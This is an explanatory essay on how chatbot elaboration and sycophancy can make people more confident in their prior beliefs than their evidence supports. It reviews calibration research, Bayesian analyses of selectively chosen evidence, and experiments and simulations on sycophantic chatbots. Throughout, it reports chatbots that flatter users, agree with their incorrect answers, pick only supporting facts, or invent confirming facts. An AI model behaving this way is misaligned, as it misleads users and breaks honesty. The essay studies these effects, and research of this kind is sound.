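# How articulate AI can make people overconfident in what they already believe

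## Prior beliefs, confidence and what it means to be overconfident

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to write answers to prompts, and a chatbot is an LLM that people can converse with. People use chatbots to look things up and to develop opinions they already have. They type in a rough view and get it back as organised prose, with reasons and examples. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to study whether such exchanges leave people surer of their opinions than they should be. Their work draws on older research into overconfidence, which means having more confidence than one's accuracy or available evidence supports.

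The Collective Intelligence Project consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries for *How the World Lives with AI*. Of these, 44.5% reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% reported feeling less certain. These answers don't show whether the added certainty is justified, since anyone who learns something true from a chatbot ought to feel more certain afterwards.

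Suppose a manager is 60% sure that remote work lowers productivity. This is her prior belief, the view she holds before she consults the AI. Her team has worked from home for a year, two projects have slipped, and she has read a few newspaper articles. She asks a chatbot to develop her view, and half a minute later she has a persuasive page. It states her position better than she had managed to, discusses informal communication and training new staff, gives an example of a firm that called its employees back, and ends with a sentence she could read out at a meeting. Nothing on the page is false. Developing a belief in this way, with reasons, examples, structure and wording, is called elaboration. The manager is now 75% sure, but it is not obvious that the 15-point increase is justified.

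### Credence, certainty and extremity

The manager's 60% is a credence, which is how probable she thinks a claim is on a scale from 0 to 1. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe such a probability as a purely internal state. There is no correct value in the world to compare it with.

Credences suit claims that are true or false. Much of what people discuss with chatbots is evaluative, for instance whether companies should call their staff back to the office. Social psychologists measure such attitudes on a scale from opposition to support, and they separate two properties of the answer. Attitude extremity is its distance from the neutral midpoint. Attitude certainty is how sure the person is of it. Rucker, Tormala, Petty and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, describe certainty as a tag on an attitude, a second judgement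 about whether the first one is correct. The two can come apart, as they do in these invented figures for the manager:

| What the manager reports | Before the page | After the page |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that remote work lowers productivity | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Support for a return to the office (0–100, neutral at 50) | 70 | 70 |
| Extremity of that attitude (distance from 50) | 20 | 20 |
| Certainty about that attitude (0–100) | 50 | 70 |

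A pollster who asked only for her opinion on office work would record no effect, even though she has become more certain of it. Rucker and colleagues report in their review that attitudes held with certainty tend to resist attack, last longer and predict behaviour better. They also describe an experiment in which Tormala and Petty gave everyone the same persuasive message but told some participants that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. No one's attitude moved towards the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of what they already believed.

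A single credence blurs this distinction, because a move from 0.60 to 0.75 both takes the manager further from the midpoint and makes her surer. It also doesn't show how firm the belief is. An economist who has read fifty studies might have the same credence of 0.60, but one good article should change the economist's credence much less than the manager's.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the claims she holds with 80% confidence turn out to be true. If only 70% of them do, she is overconfident, and if 95% do, she is underconfident. One false claim held at 70% doesn't show that a person is a bad judge, but 10,000 independent claims held at 70%, of which only 25 were true, would. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed. When people gave ranges that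 should have contained the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. Weather forecasters, who put probabilities on their forecasts every day, were much better calibrated.

Suppose the manager holds a hundred opinions with 60% confidence each, and sixty of them are true, so she is perfectly calibrated. She then asks a chatbot to elaborate on all of them, and her confidence in each rises to 75%. Sixty are still true, so she is now overconfident by 15 points, though nobody could identify a particular opinion where she went wrong. If the exercise had raised her confidence mainly in the true opinions, she would have learned something.

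A person can also be overconfident in a single belief, whether or not it is true, if their confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. Suppose the manager goes from 60% to 75% confident that remote work lowers productivity. If it does, her new estimate is closer to the truth, but she is still overconfident in this sense if nothing she read justified the increase.

Researchers also use the word for other errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate overestimation (a student believes she got five quiz answers right when she got three), overplacement (she believes she came top when half the class beat her) and overprecision (excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate). The manager's possible error is overprecision. In Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants became surer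 of their political opinions after talking with agreeable chatbots, and also more inclined to think themselves better than average in intelligence and empathy. The second effect is overplacement, which a person could show without being any surer about politics.

### Amplification, persuasion and trust

When the manager goes from 60% to 75%, she becomes more confident in a view she already held, which is amplification. If the page had lowered her confidence to 40%, she would have moved towards a new view, which is persuasion. Attitude researchers sometimes use "amplification" differently. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker, 2008) uses it to mean that certainty strengthens whatever effect an attitude already tends to have on thought and behaviour.

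A rise in confidence does not by itself show that AI has amplified a prior belief. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of thirty, on topics from investment to public policy, and asked which way they were leaning. Some of them then talked to a chatbot. On average, the conversations moved choices away from the initial leaning by 0.22 standard deviations, yet participants' confidence that they had made the best decision rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. They had become more confident in their final choice, which often differed from their initial leaning.

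People can trust an AI's answer without having a prior view on the question. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people LLM answers to hard questions, many of which they could hardly have answered alone, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. For the manager, who is judging her own claim rather than an LLM's answer, this result is only a hint that people can mistake length for knowledge.

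### Wording, reasons, agreement and praise

A chatbot's reply usually combines several things that should affect a reader's confidence differently. The manager's page is well written and gives reasons, some of them new to her. The chatbot may also begin by agreeing with her and praising her observation as sharp. The good writing should not make her more confident, because better phrasing doesn't make a claim more probable, although readers do respond to processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information. A true fact that she did not know may justify some extra confidence, depending on how the chatbot came to select it. The chatbot's agreement is informative only if it would have disagreed had she been wrong, and its praise is about her, so it has no bearing on remote work.

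Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy, differs from elaboration. A chatbot that builds the case the manager asked for without flattering her is only following her instructions, but it still gives her a persuasive page. Researchers also define sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists usages that range from agreeing with factual errors to leaving a user's framing unquestioned. Its experiments isolate agreement by giving agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and style. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation and traced the rise in extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. That is a reason to watch the arguments the manager receives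 more closely than the compliments.

### The argument in three premises

The suspicion about the manager's 15 points comes down to a short argument:

1. Articulate elaboration of a view raises the confidence of the person who holds it.
2. The model would have elaborated the view about as well had it been false.
3. Users do not discount for this.

If all three premises hold, users become more confident than their evidence justifies. A page that the chatbot would have produced whether or not the manager's belief was true cannot help the manager tell if it is true. The page's likelihood ratio (how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) is close to 1. Each premise is an empirical claim, though, and could be wrong.

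Premise 1 would be false if people who received elaborations of their views ended up no surer than similar people who had spent the same time thinking alone. This could happen because an argument can look weaker written out in full than it did in one's head, and a chatbot may bring up the other side unasked. Rathje and colleagues predicted that an ordinary, unprompted GPT model would make people's attitudes more extreme, but the effect was not significant, as Iyer (2025) notes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*.

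Premise 2, that a chatbot argues about as well for false views as for true ones, would be refuted if chatbots wrote feeble, hedging pages for false opinions and strong ones for true opinions. A strong page would then be real evidence. Users can check by asking for the opposite case. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter; either question is likely to bring an affirming reply. Ruben, in *i love to be right*, describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy refined a blog post with an LLM for four hours, then asked it for the opposite case and found that convincing too. Firmer evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed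 it. How well an LLM can argue for a false view still depends on the material it has. It has poor material for arguing that the Earth is flat and plenty for either side of the dispute about remote work, so the premise is safest where the question is contested.

Premise 3 would be false if users made the correction themselves. The manager might recognize that she got a case for her view because she asked for one, and that she could have got the opposite case the same way. She might then go back to 60%, or to 62% because one fact was new to her. An experimenter could test this by showing the same page to people who had requested it and to people who believed an impartial reviewer had written it. If those who had requested it discounted it, their confidence would rise less. The limited evidence suggests that people discount too little. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw agreeing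 chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

Even people free of vanity and wishful thinking can fail to discount evidence chosen to fit their beliefs. Batista and Griffiths imagine a perfectly rational reasoner who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives examples the chatbot chose to fit it. If she takes them for a fair sample of the world, she becomes more confident as they accumulate. A population of such reasoners would get no closer to the truth on average, but each member would become more convinced of whatever hypothesis she had typed in.

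### Measuring overconfidence when nobody knows the answer

Calibration can only be measured when there is a fact to check a belief against. A forecast of rain can be checked the next day. "Remote work lowers productivity" is harder to check because the answer depends on the job, the firm and the measure of output, and there is no fact that "companies should call their staff back" can be checked against. Experimenters have found partial ways around this problem.

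Some researchers set a problem whose answer only they know. Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot then supplied another set of three numbers, and the participant guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even. If someone had guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 would fit that guess and 2-8-14 would disprove it. With an ordinary chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, although only 5.9% of participants finished with the right rule. When the chatbot drew on a random list of even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

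This result shows overconfidence directly, because the correct answer is known. But the task differs from the manager's situation, since the stakes are low and nobody arrives with a long-standing opinion about number sequences. About one in six participants in the random-list group also left without giving a final rating, which makes the size of the fall less certain.

Researchers usually measure changes in real opinions by asking people for their opinion and their confidence separately, before and after a conversation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 200 people who discussed content moderation, single-use plastics and the four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. But participants whose chatbot was instructed to put accuracy before agreement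 were more likely to lose confidence than those who had the unmodified one, an effect that opinion ratings alone would have missed. The two measures can also rise together by different amounts. Iyer reports that after people talked to the agreeing chatbot of Rathje and colleagues, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. Such ratings show that people's opinions or confidence changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. To separate the effect of the chatbot from that of spending ten minutes on the topic, a study also needs participants who have no chatbot to talk to.

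Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. They also compared people who leaned in opposite directions, which can reveal overconfidence even when the truth is unknown. Suppose a hundred managers are 60% sure that remote work lowers productivity, another hundred are 60% sure that it does not, and the same chatbot raises everyone's confidence in their own view to 75%. Whichever view is correct, exactly half of the managers are right. Their average confidence has risen from 60% to 75% while their accuracy has stayed at 50%, so they have become more overconfident as a group.

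In the experiment, the opposing camps' views moved closer together. Participants also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with a correct answer, so at least part of their added confidence was probably justified. But they were talking through a decision they still had to make, while the manager had asked for one side of a case, which gives a chatbot much less reason to mention the other.

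## How much confidence an argument made on request deserves

A manager was 60% sure that remote work lowers productivity. She asked a chatbot for a page arguing that it does, and after reading it she was 75% sure. Whether the page justified that rise depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting a page this good if her view is true divided by the probability of getting one this good if her view is false.

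### The manager's page as evidence

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A credence of 0.60 means odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(page if the view is true) ÷ P(page if the view is false)

Suppose the manager thinks the chatbot was three times as likely to write a page this good if she is right as if she is wrong. Her odds then rise to 4.5 to 1, a confidence of about 0.82. If the chatbot would have written an equally good page either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 0.60. She actually moved to 0.75, which corresponds to a ratio of 2. To defend that move, she would have to believe that the chatbot would be only half as likely to write so good a page if remote work did not harm productivity.

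*The Bottom Line*, an essay about a box that may contain a diamond, contrasts two people who write down a conclusion. A curious inquirer examines the box first, so her conclusion depends on what she found. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more, so his conclusion is evidence only of who paid. Likewise, the conclusion on the manager's page is evidence only of the request she typed.

The facts on the page are harder to assess, because they may all be true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*,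 calculates the probability that the coin favours heads. It is 0.89 if the speaker chose those three flips in advance, since each head doubles the odds. It is 0.06 if the speaker reports every head and no tails, since the other seven flips must then have been tails. It is 0.59 if the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, since even the coin that favours tails gives three or more heads in ten flips 70% of the time.

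A chatbot that builds a case on request is most like this last speaker. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of remote work, each with a two-thirds chance of pointing the right way. If the chatbot picked one at random and it showed lower productivity, the manager could raise her confidence from 0.60 to 0.75. If the chatbot instead looked for a trial that supported her, she would learn just that at least one of the ten did, which was almost certain anyway, and her confidence should rise to only about 0.604. But if only one trial had ever been run, the chatbot would have had no others to choose from, and she could move to 0.75. The weight of evidence selected to support a conclusion depends on how many facts there were to pick from, which a reader new to the subject seldom knows.

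### When a requested argument is real evidence

The manager still shouldn't ignore every argument she has asked for. Unlike the ideal reasoner of probability theory, real people haven't thought of every argument that follows from what they know, so a good argument can show them something they had missed. It hardly matters why an argument was made if readers can check it for themselves. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to prove that 221 is not a prime number, it can answer that 13 × 17 = 221. The chatbot is responding to a one-sided request, but no such factorisation would exist if 221 were prime, so anyone who checks the multiplication should become certain that it isn't.

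Arguments about remote work don't come with that kind of check, but some will still be new to the manager. If she had never considered how new employees learn by overhearing their colleagues, she has a reason to think again. If she had, her 60% already reflected it, and it would be a mistake to count it again because it now has its own paragraph. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing whatever you dislike because somebody selected it. Someone who knows the arguments for her own side well has no reason to think that a case against it leaves out new ones in her favour, so she has to deal with its facts as they stand.

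The strength of the whole case can also be informative. In the comments below his essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to a clever arguer who may or may not have many good points. The listener should grow more confident as the points accumulate and less confident when the arguer stops, because she then learns that there are no more. She should end up more confident than she began if the case is stronger than she would expect from a skilled advocate with balanced evidence, less confident if it is weaker, and no more or less confident if it is as strong as expected. This is harder to apply to chatbots, which can fill a page on almost anything and rarely stop because they have run out of points.

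dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that convincing arguments are harder to make for false claims, so that a convincing argument is some evidence even when the arguer chose the conclusion beforehand. Experiments can put a number on "some". Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. An adviser then argued by text message for an answer that the researchers had assigned, true or false. In their fourth experiment the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the last conversation always set the adviser against the participant's own answer. Dividing the success rates for true and false answers gives a likelihood ratio for the event "this adviser convinced me":

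| Result of the last conversation | Adviser had the true answer | Adviser had the false answer | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM convinces the participant | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| LLM fails to convince | 22% | 37% | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Human convinces the participant | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Human fails to convince | 35% | 67% | 0.5 | 0.44 |

On these figures, someone who starts at 60% and finds an LLM's case convincing should become about five points more confident. The manager's 15-point increase would be about right if an ordinary person had convinced her. An unconvincing case from an LLM should lower her confidence by more than a convincing one raises it. The ratios are rough, because the LLM's advantage when arguing for the truth just missed statistical significance, and there were too few conversations to establish that humans and LLMs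 differ in this respect. Across all four experiments, in 677 conversations where the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison, LLMs persuaded 81% of participants when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood, a ratio of 1.14.

Most of the difference came from what participants already knew. People who were 90% confident of a correct answer were hard to talk out of it, and at that confidence the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. The manager, at 60%, is closer to the second group, so her being convinced shows little. Her case differs in other ways, though. The advisers argued against what participants believed, and LLMs that were assigned a false answer made false statements in 94% of conversations, whereas everything on her page is true.

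A convincing argument does seem to be more informative when the LLM making it is restricted to true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an LLM argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. When the LLM was free to lie, it raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale or lowered it by 12.1, and the difference in size was not significant. When told to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points and raised it by only 4.6. Very large shifts were also more common on the side that was usually right. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Some of that gap may be due to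 the scale, since people started at 55 on average and had more room to move down than up. Still, the gap fits the idea that an overwhelming case is better evidence than a merely good one.

However, readers may not be good at recognising which case is better. Costello and colleagues' participants rated the LLM's arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), LLMs debating subjective questions won more often when they defended positions that matched their own prior answers, but their arguments for positions that conflicted with those answers tended to be rated higher for quality.

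The manager could also ask for a verdict instead of an argument. Suppose a model gives the right answer to 80% of questions like hers, and she asks whether remote work lowers productivity without revealing what she thinks. A "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises her confidence from 0.60 to 0.86. If she states her view first, the same "yes" is much weaker evidence. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which LLMs agreed with users' incorrect answers 63.7% of the time on average. Even if such a model always agreed with users who were right, its agreement would be at most 1.6 times as likely when the user was right as when the user was wrong, which would raise the manager's confidence only to 0.70.

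A user's opinion can be evidence, as the manager's is after a year of watching her team, so an LLM isn't always wrong to change its answer after hearing it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares an LLM's probability estimates when the question includes no opinion, an unnamed third party's opinion, or the user's opinion. It counts the extra shift that occurs because the opinion is the user's as sycophancy, and it found such shifts in several LLMs. Telling the model not to be sycophantic may not help. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), that instruction left one model as biased towards the user as before and made another, GPT-4.1, biased against the user. Users can avoid both biases by leaving their opinion out of the question.

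### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

So far the manager has received only one page. Batista and Griffiths consider what happens when a person keeps asking for more evidence. Their perfectly rational reasoner has seen some initial data, d₀, and holds a credence p(h|d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the chatbot which one she picked.

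An unbiased source ignores h* and draws its next piece of data from the true process. The reasoner multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. As the data accumulate, her credence shifts toward the hypothesis that predicts them best. If one of her hypotheses matches the true process, her credence in it approaches 1.

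A sycophantic source instead draws its data from p(d|h*), so it supplies what the user would expect to see if her stated hypothesis, h*, were true. She doesn't know this and updates as before. If she knew, she wouldn't update at all, because data generated from h* contains no information except which hypothesis she typed.

An example with two hypotheses, A and B, shows the effect. She gives A a credence of 0.7 and tells the chatbot so, and each confirming datum is four times likelier under A than under B. Her starting odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1:

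| Confirming data received | Odds for A | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 9.33 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 149 | 0.99 |

Three agreeable examples have made her almost certain, and the truth about A and B has not entered the calculation anywhere.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such reasoners, belief does not change. Suppose 1,000 people have a credence of 0.7 in A, and a datum favouring A turns up 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. About 700 people type A into the chatbot, and 560 of them receive a datum that favours it. The other 300 type B, and 60 of them receive a datum that favours A by chance. So 620 people rise to 0.90, while the remaining 380 see a datum that favours B and fall to 0.37. The average is still 0.70. This holds in general because the chatbot produces each datum, across all users, as often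 as the users expected to see it. As the exchanges continue, about 700 people become nearly certain of A and 300 nearly certain of B.

This is overconfidence in the sense of poor calibration. If hypotheses that people believe with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, the group began well calibrated. At the end its members are almost certain, but 30% of them are wrong if A is true and 70% are wrong if B is true. Since A is true 70% of the time, an average of 42% are wrong. A survey that recorded only the average belief would show no change.

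The result about averages assumes that people state each hypothesis in proportion to their credence in it. Someone like the manager would probably always type the view she thinks more likely. If all 1,000 people typed A, 800 would receive evidence for it, and the average credence would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 after one exchange, so the group would drift towards the view it already favoured. Individuals become surer for no good reason under either assumption.

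### Testing the prediction with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with the 2-4-6 puzzle, whose hidden rule is simply "three even numbers". They assigned people at random to one of five versions of GPT-5.1, which differed in their instructions. Four of them gave these results:

| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, 0–100 scale |
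|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The random list serves as the unbiased source because its sequences follow the true rule and don't depend on the participant's guess. The default chatbot and the one instructed to confirm guesses produced statistically equivalent results for both discovery and confidence, within the margins the researchers had set. A fifth chatbot was told to validate participants enthusiastically but was given no instructions about choosing sequences. With it, 11.8% of participants discovered the rule, so there is no sign that praise made discovery any harder than the default did.

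People who used the default chatbot ended up more confident than people who saw the random list, mostly because the list created doubt that the chatbot did not. Few people in any group found the rule, so a large loss of confidence was appropriate.

The evidence about discovery is weaker than the evidence about confidence. Participants whose chatbot confirmed their guesses found the rule less often than those whose chatbot contradicted them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The comparison between 5.9% and 29.5% was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not listed it among their predictions.

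The higher dropout rate in the random-list group (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses) cannot explain the fall in confidence. If every missing participant had stayed as confident as at the start, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

The finding comes from a low-stakes puzzle that the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, so it is harder to judge how far it applies to real opinions. Batista and Griffiths suggest the effect could be weaker for deeply held beliefs, because they may be harder to shift, or stronger, because developers have trained models to be especially careful not to give offence about them.

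### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

If the trouble lies in the user's ignorance of how the chatbot selects its evidence, then honest chatbots and better-informed users ought to fix it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated both remedies. They wanted to explain how some people come to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence after long conversations with chatbots. Their user is again a perfect reasoner, and she is trying to settle a yes-or-no question. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

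1. The user states an opinion, choosing "yes" or "no" with probabilities that match her current credence.
2. The chatbot privately samples two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it responds sycophantically and reports whatever will most raise the user's credence in the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts truthfully and at random.
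4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% confident, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. They cite an estimate that π is between 50% and 70% for leading models.

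A user who believes the chatbot is impartial almost never becomes certain of a falsehood if it really is impartial. The share of users who do rises with the chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, and reaches half at π = 1. At that point the replies contain no information about the world, and the opinion a user states first determines her final belief. A comparison chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misleads fewer people at every level of π, so sycophancy does harm beyond that of the false statements.

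In a second set of simulations the chatbot could report only true facts, though it still chose which. The rate was lower but still rose with π. When a user states the wrong answer, at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports it 64% of the time, although only 40% of all facts do. When she states the right answer, the chatbot has a supporting fact 84% of the time. Truthfulness therefore helps because it favours users who are right. But if the chatbot is always sycophantic, then once a user's credence in the wrong answer passes about 0.71, more than half of the facts she hears will support it. She then tends to move further from the truth, even though every fact she hears is accurate. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a different mathematical model and also finds a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies what a person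 already believed.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a warning. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so, and she estimates π from the conversation while trying to answer the original question. The table gives the levels of π at which false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot:

| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
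|---|---|---|
| User assumes it is impartial | 0.1 and above | 0.1 and above, at lower rates |
| User knows it may be sycophantic | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 and above |

Warning users about sycophancy greatly reduced the rates of false certainty. It worked best when the sycophancy was blatant, because users soon notice that a chatbot agrees with everything and start ignoring it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is still informative some of the time, so a sensible user keeps giving its replies some weight, and an unlucky run of them can mislead her. Among warned users, the chatbot that reported only true facts caused more false certainty than the one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective reporting is harder to detect when every reported fact is true.

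They compare this to an economics result called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor influences a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor commissions a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she fully understands how the test was designed.

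The judge is still not overconfident, because she correctly thinks that each flagged defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty. The warned user is in a similar position. She understands the chatbot correctly except that she does not know π, so her credences are well calibrated when averaged over all the values of π that she considered possible. By the rules of probability, on that average, a user who starts at 50% can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. The excess that Chandra and colleagues found at particular levels of π is real but small, and they argue that it matters because so many people use chatbots.

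Real users are unlikely to do as well as this one, who infers how sycophantic the chatbot is from how closely its replies follow her opinions. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers relied on an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row as much as on one that had been right four times. The LLMs were instructed to argue for assigned answers, so the experiments did not test sycophancy, but the result suggests that people find it hard to judge a source from its conversation alone.

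The simulations also leave out much that would protect a real person. The simulated user has no other source of information, so she can't read a newspaper, ask a colleague or run a test of her own. She knows exactly how strongly each fact bears on the question, and she treats the facts as independent of one another. Chandra and colleagues report that the general pattern holds when they change the simulation's settings, and that a user who begins closer to the truth is less often misled. Other evidence is needed to tell whether real conversations follow this pattern. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that, in logs of delusional conversations, a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

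The manager had only one exchange, but her page contained three points: informal communication, the training of new staff, and the firm that called its employees back. If she treated the points as a fair sample and gave each the weight that a fact has in these simulations, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her confidence would rise from 0.60 to 0.84. It rose only to 0.75, so by that standard she discounted the page somewhat. But if the chatbot could have found three such points whether or not she was right, she didn't discount it enough. Unlike the simulated user, she can also look at her own team's output, which the chatbot did not select.

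## Why text that is easy to read seems more likely to be true

The three points on the manager's page were clear and well organised, so they felt easy to take in, a quality called high processing fluency. In many experiments, people have been somewhat more likely to accept a statement when it was easy to process, whether or not it was true. If chatbot prose has the same effect, good writing could explain part of the manager's 15-point rise in confidence, and that part would be unjustified.

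### What makes a statement easy to process

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, distinguishes how easily people make out words from how easily they understand them. The first depends on things like the typeface or the speaker's accent, and the second on simple wording, a helpful context and background knowledge. Repetition makes both easier, and a story whose parts fit together is easier to understand than one that contradicts itself. People can also feel ease or difficulty in their own thinking, for instance when they try to come up with reasons.

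In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile", printed on white in either dark blue or light blue. People were more likely to judge the same statement true when it was in dark blue, which was easier to read. Schwarz's review describes similar results for sayings that rhyme and for speakers whose accents are easy to understand. In another experiment, some people judged whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others judged whether he was dead. A photograph of him, which made either claim easier to process, made both groups more likely to accept the claim they were given.

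Schwarz argues that people are sensitive to the feeling of ease but bad at identifying where it comes from. In one experiment, participants expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read typeface. People interpret the feeling according to the question they are trying to answer. They take ease as a sign of familiarity when trying to remember whether they have seen a word before, and as a sign of truth when judging a claim.

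People judging a claim may consider whether it fits what they know, is consistent, has supporting evidence, is believed by others and comes from a credible source. They can check each of these carefully or go by how easy the claim is to think about. In one experiment, participants watched a group discussion and estimated how many people would share an opinion they had heard in it. They estimated 57% after hearing the opinion once, 67% after hearing one speaker voice it three times and 72% after hearing it from three speakers. A chatbot that states a manager's view in the first line, defends it in the middle and restates it at the end is also one speaker repeating an opinion.

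Text that is easy to read can also make people check it less. Song and Schwarz warned participants that some questions might be flawed, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people, when asked directly, know that the Ark was Noah's. Yet 88% of those who read the question in a clear typeface missed the error and answered "two", compared with 52% of those who read it in a typeface that was hard to read.

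### Repetition, belief and confidence

Much of the evidence on ease and truth concerns repetition. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues held three sessions, two weeks apart, and in each one asked people to rate how confident they were that 60 statements were true. Some statements were repeated, and the more often people had seen a statement, the more confident they were in it, even if it was false. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

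The size of the effect varied considerably between studies, depending partly on the type of statement and the instructions participants received when they first saw it. Most experiments on repetition also use trivia that participants see twice, word for word, within a single session. People have little stake in such statements and little besides familiarity to judge them by, so the average effect may be a poor estimate of the effect on opinions they have held for years.

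Judging a statement true is different from being sure of that judgement. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, measured both. Their 247 participants made 29,490 judgements about difficult trivia, such as whether Spanish is the official language of Angola, and rated their certainty in each from 1 to 6. Repeating a statement raised certainty by about 0.7 to 0.9 points when participants judged it true, and by about 0.2 to 0.4 points when they judged it false. Whether the statement was actually true made no consistent difference. The effect of repetition was weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

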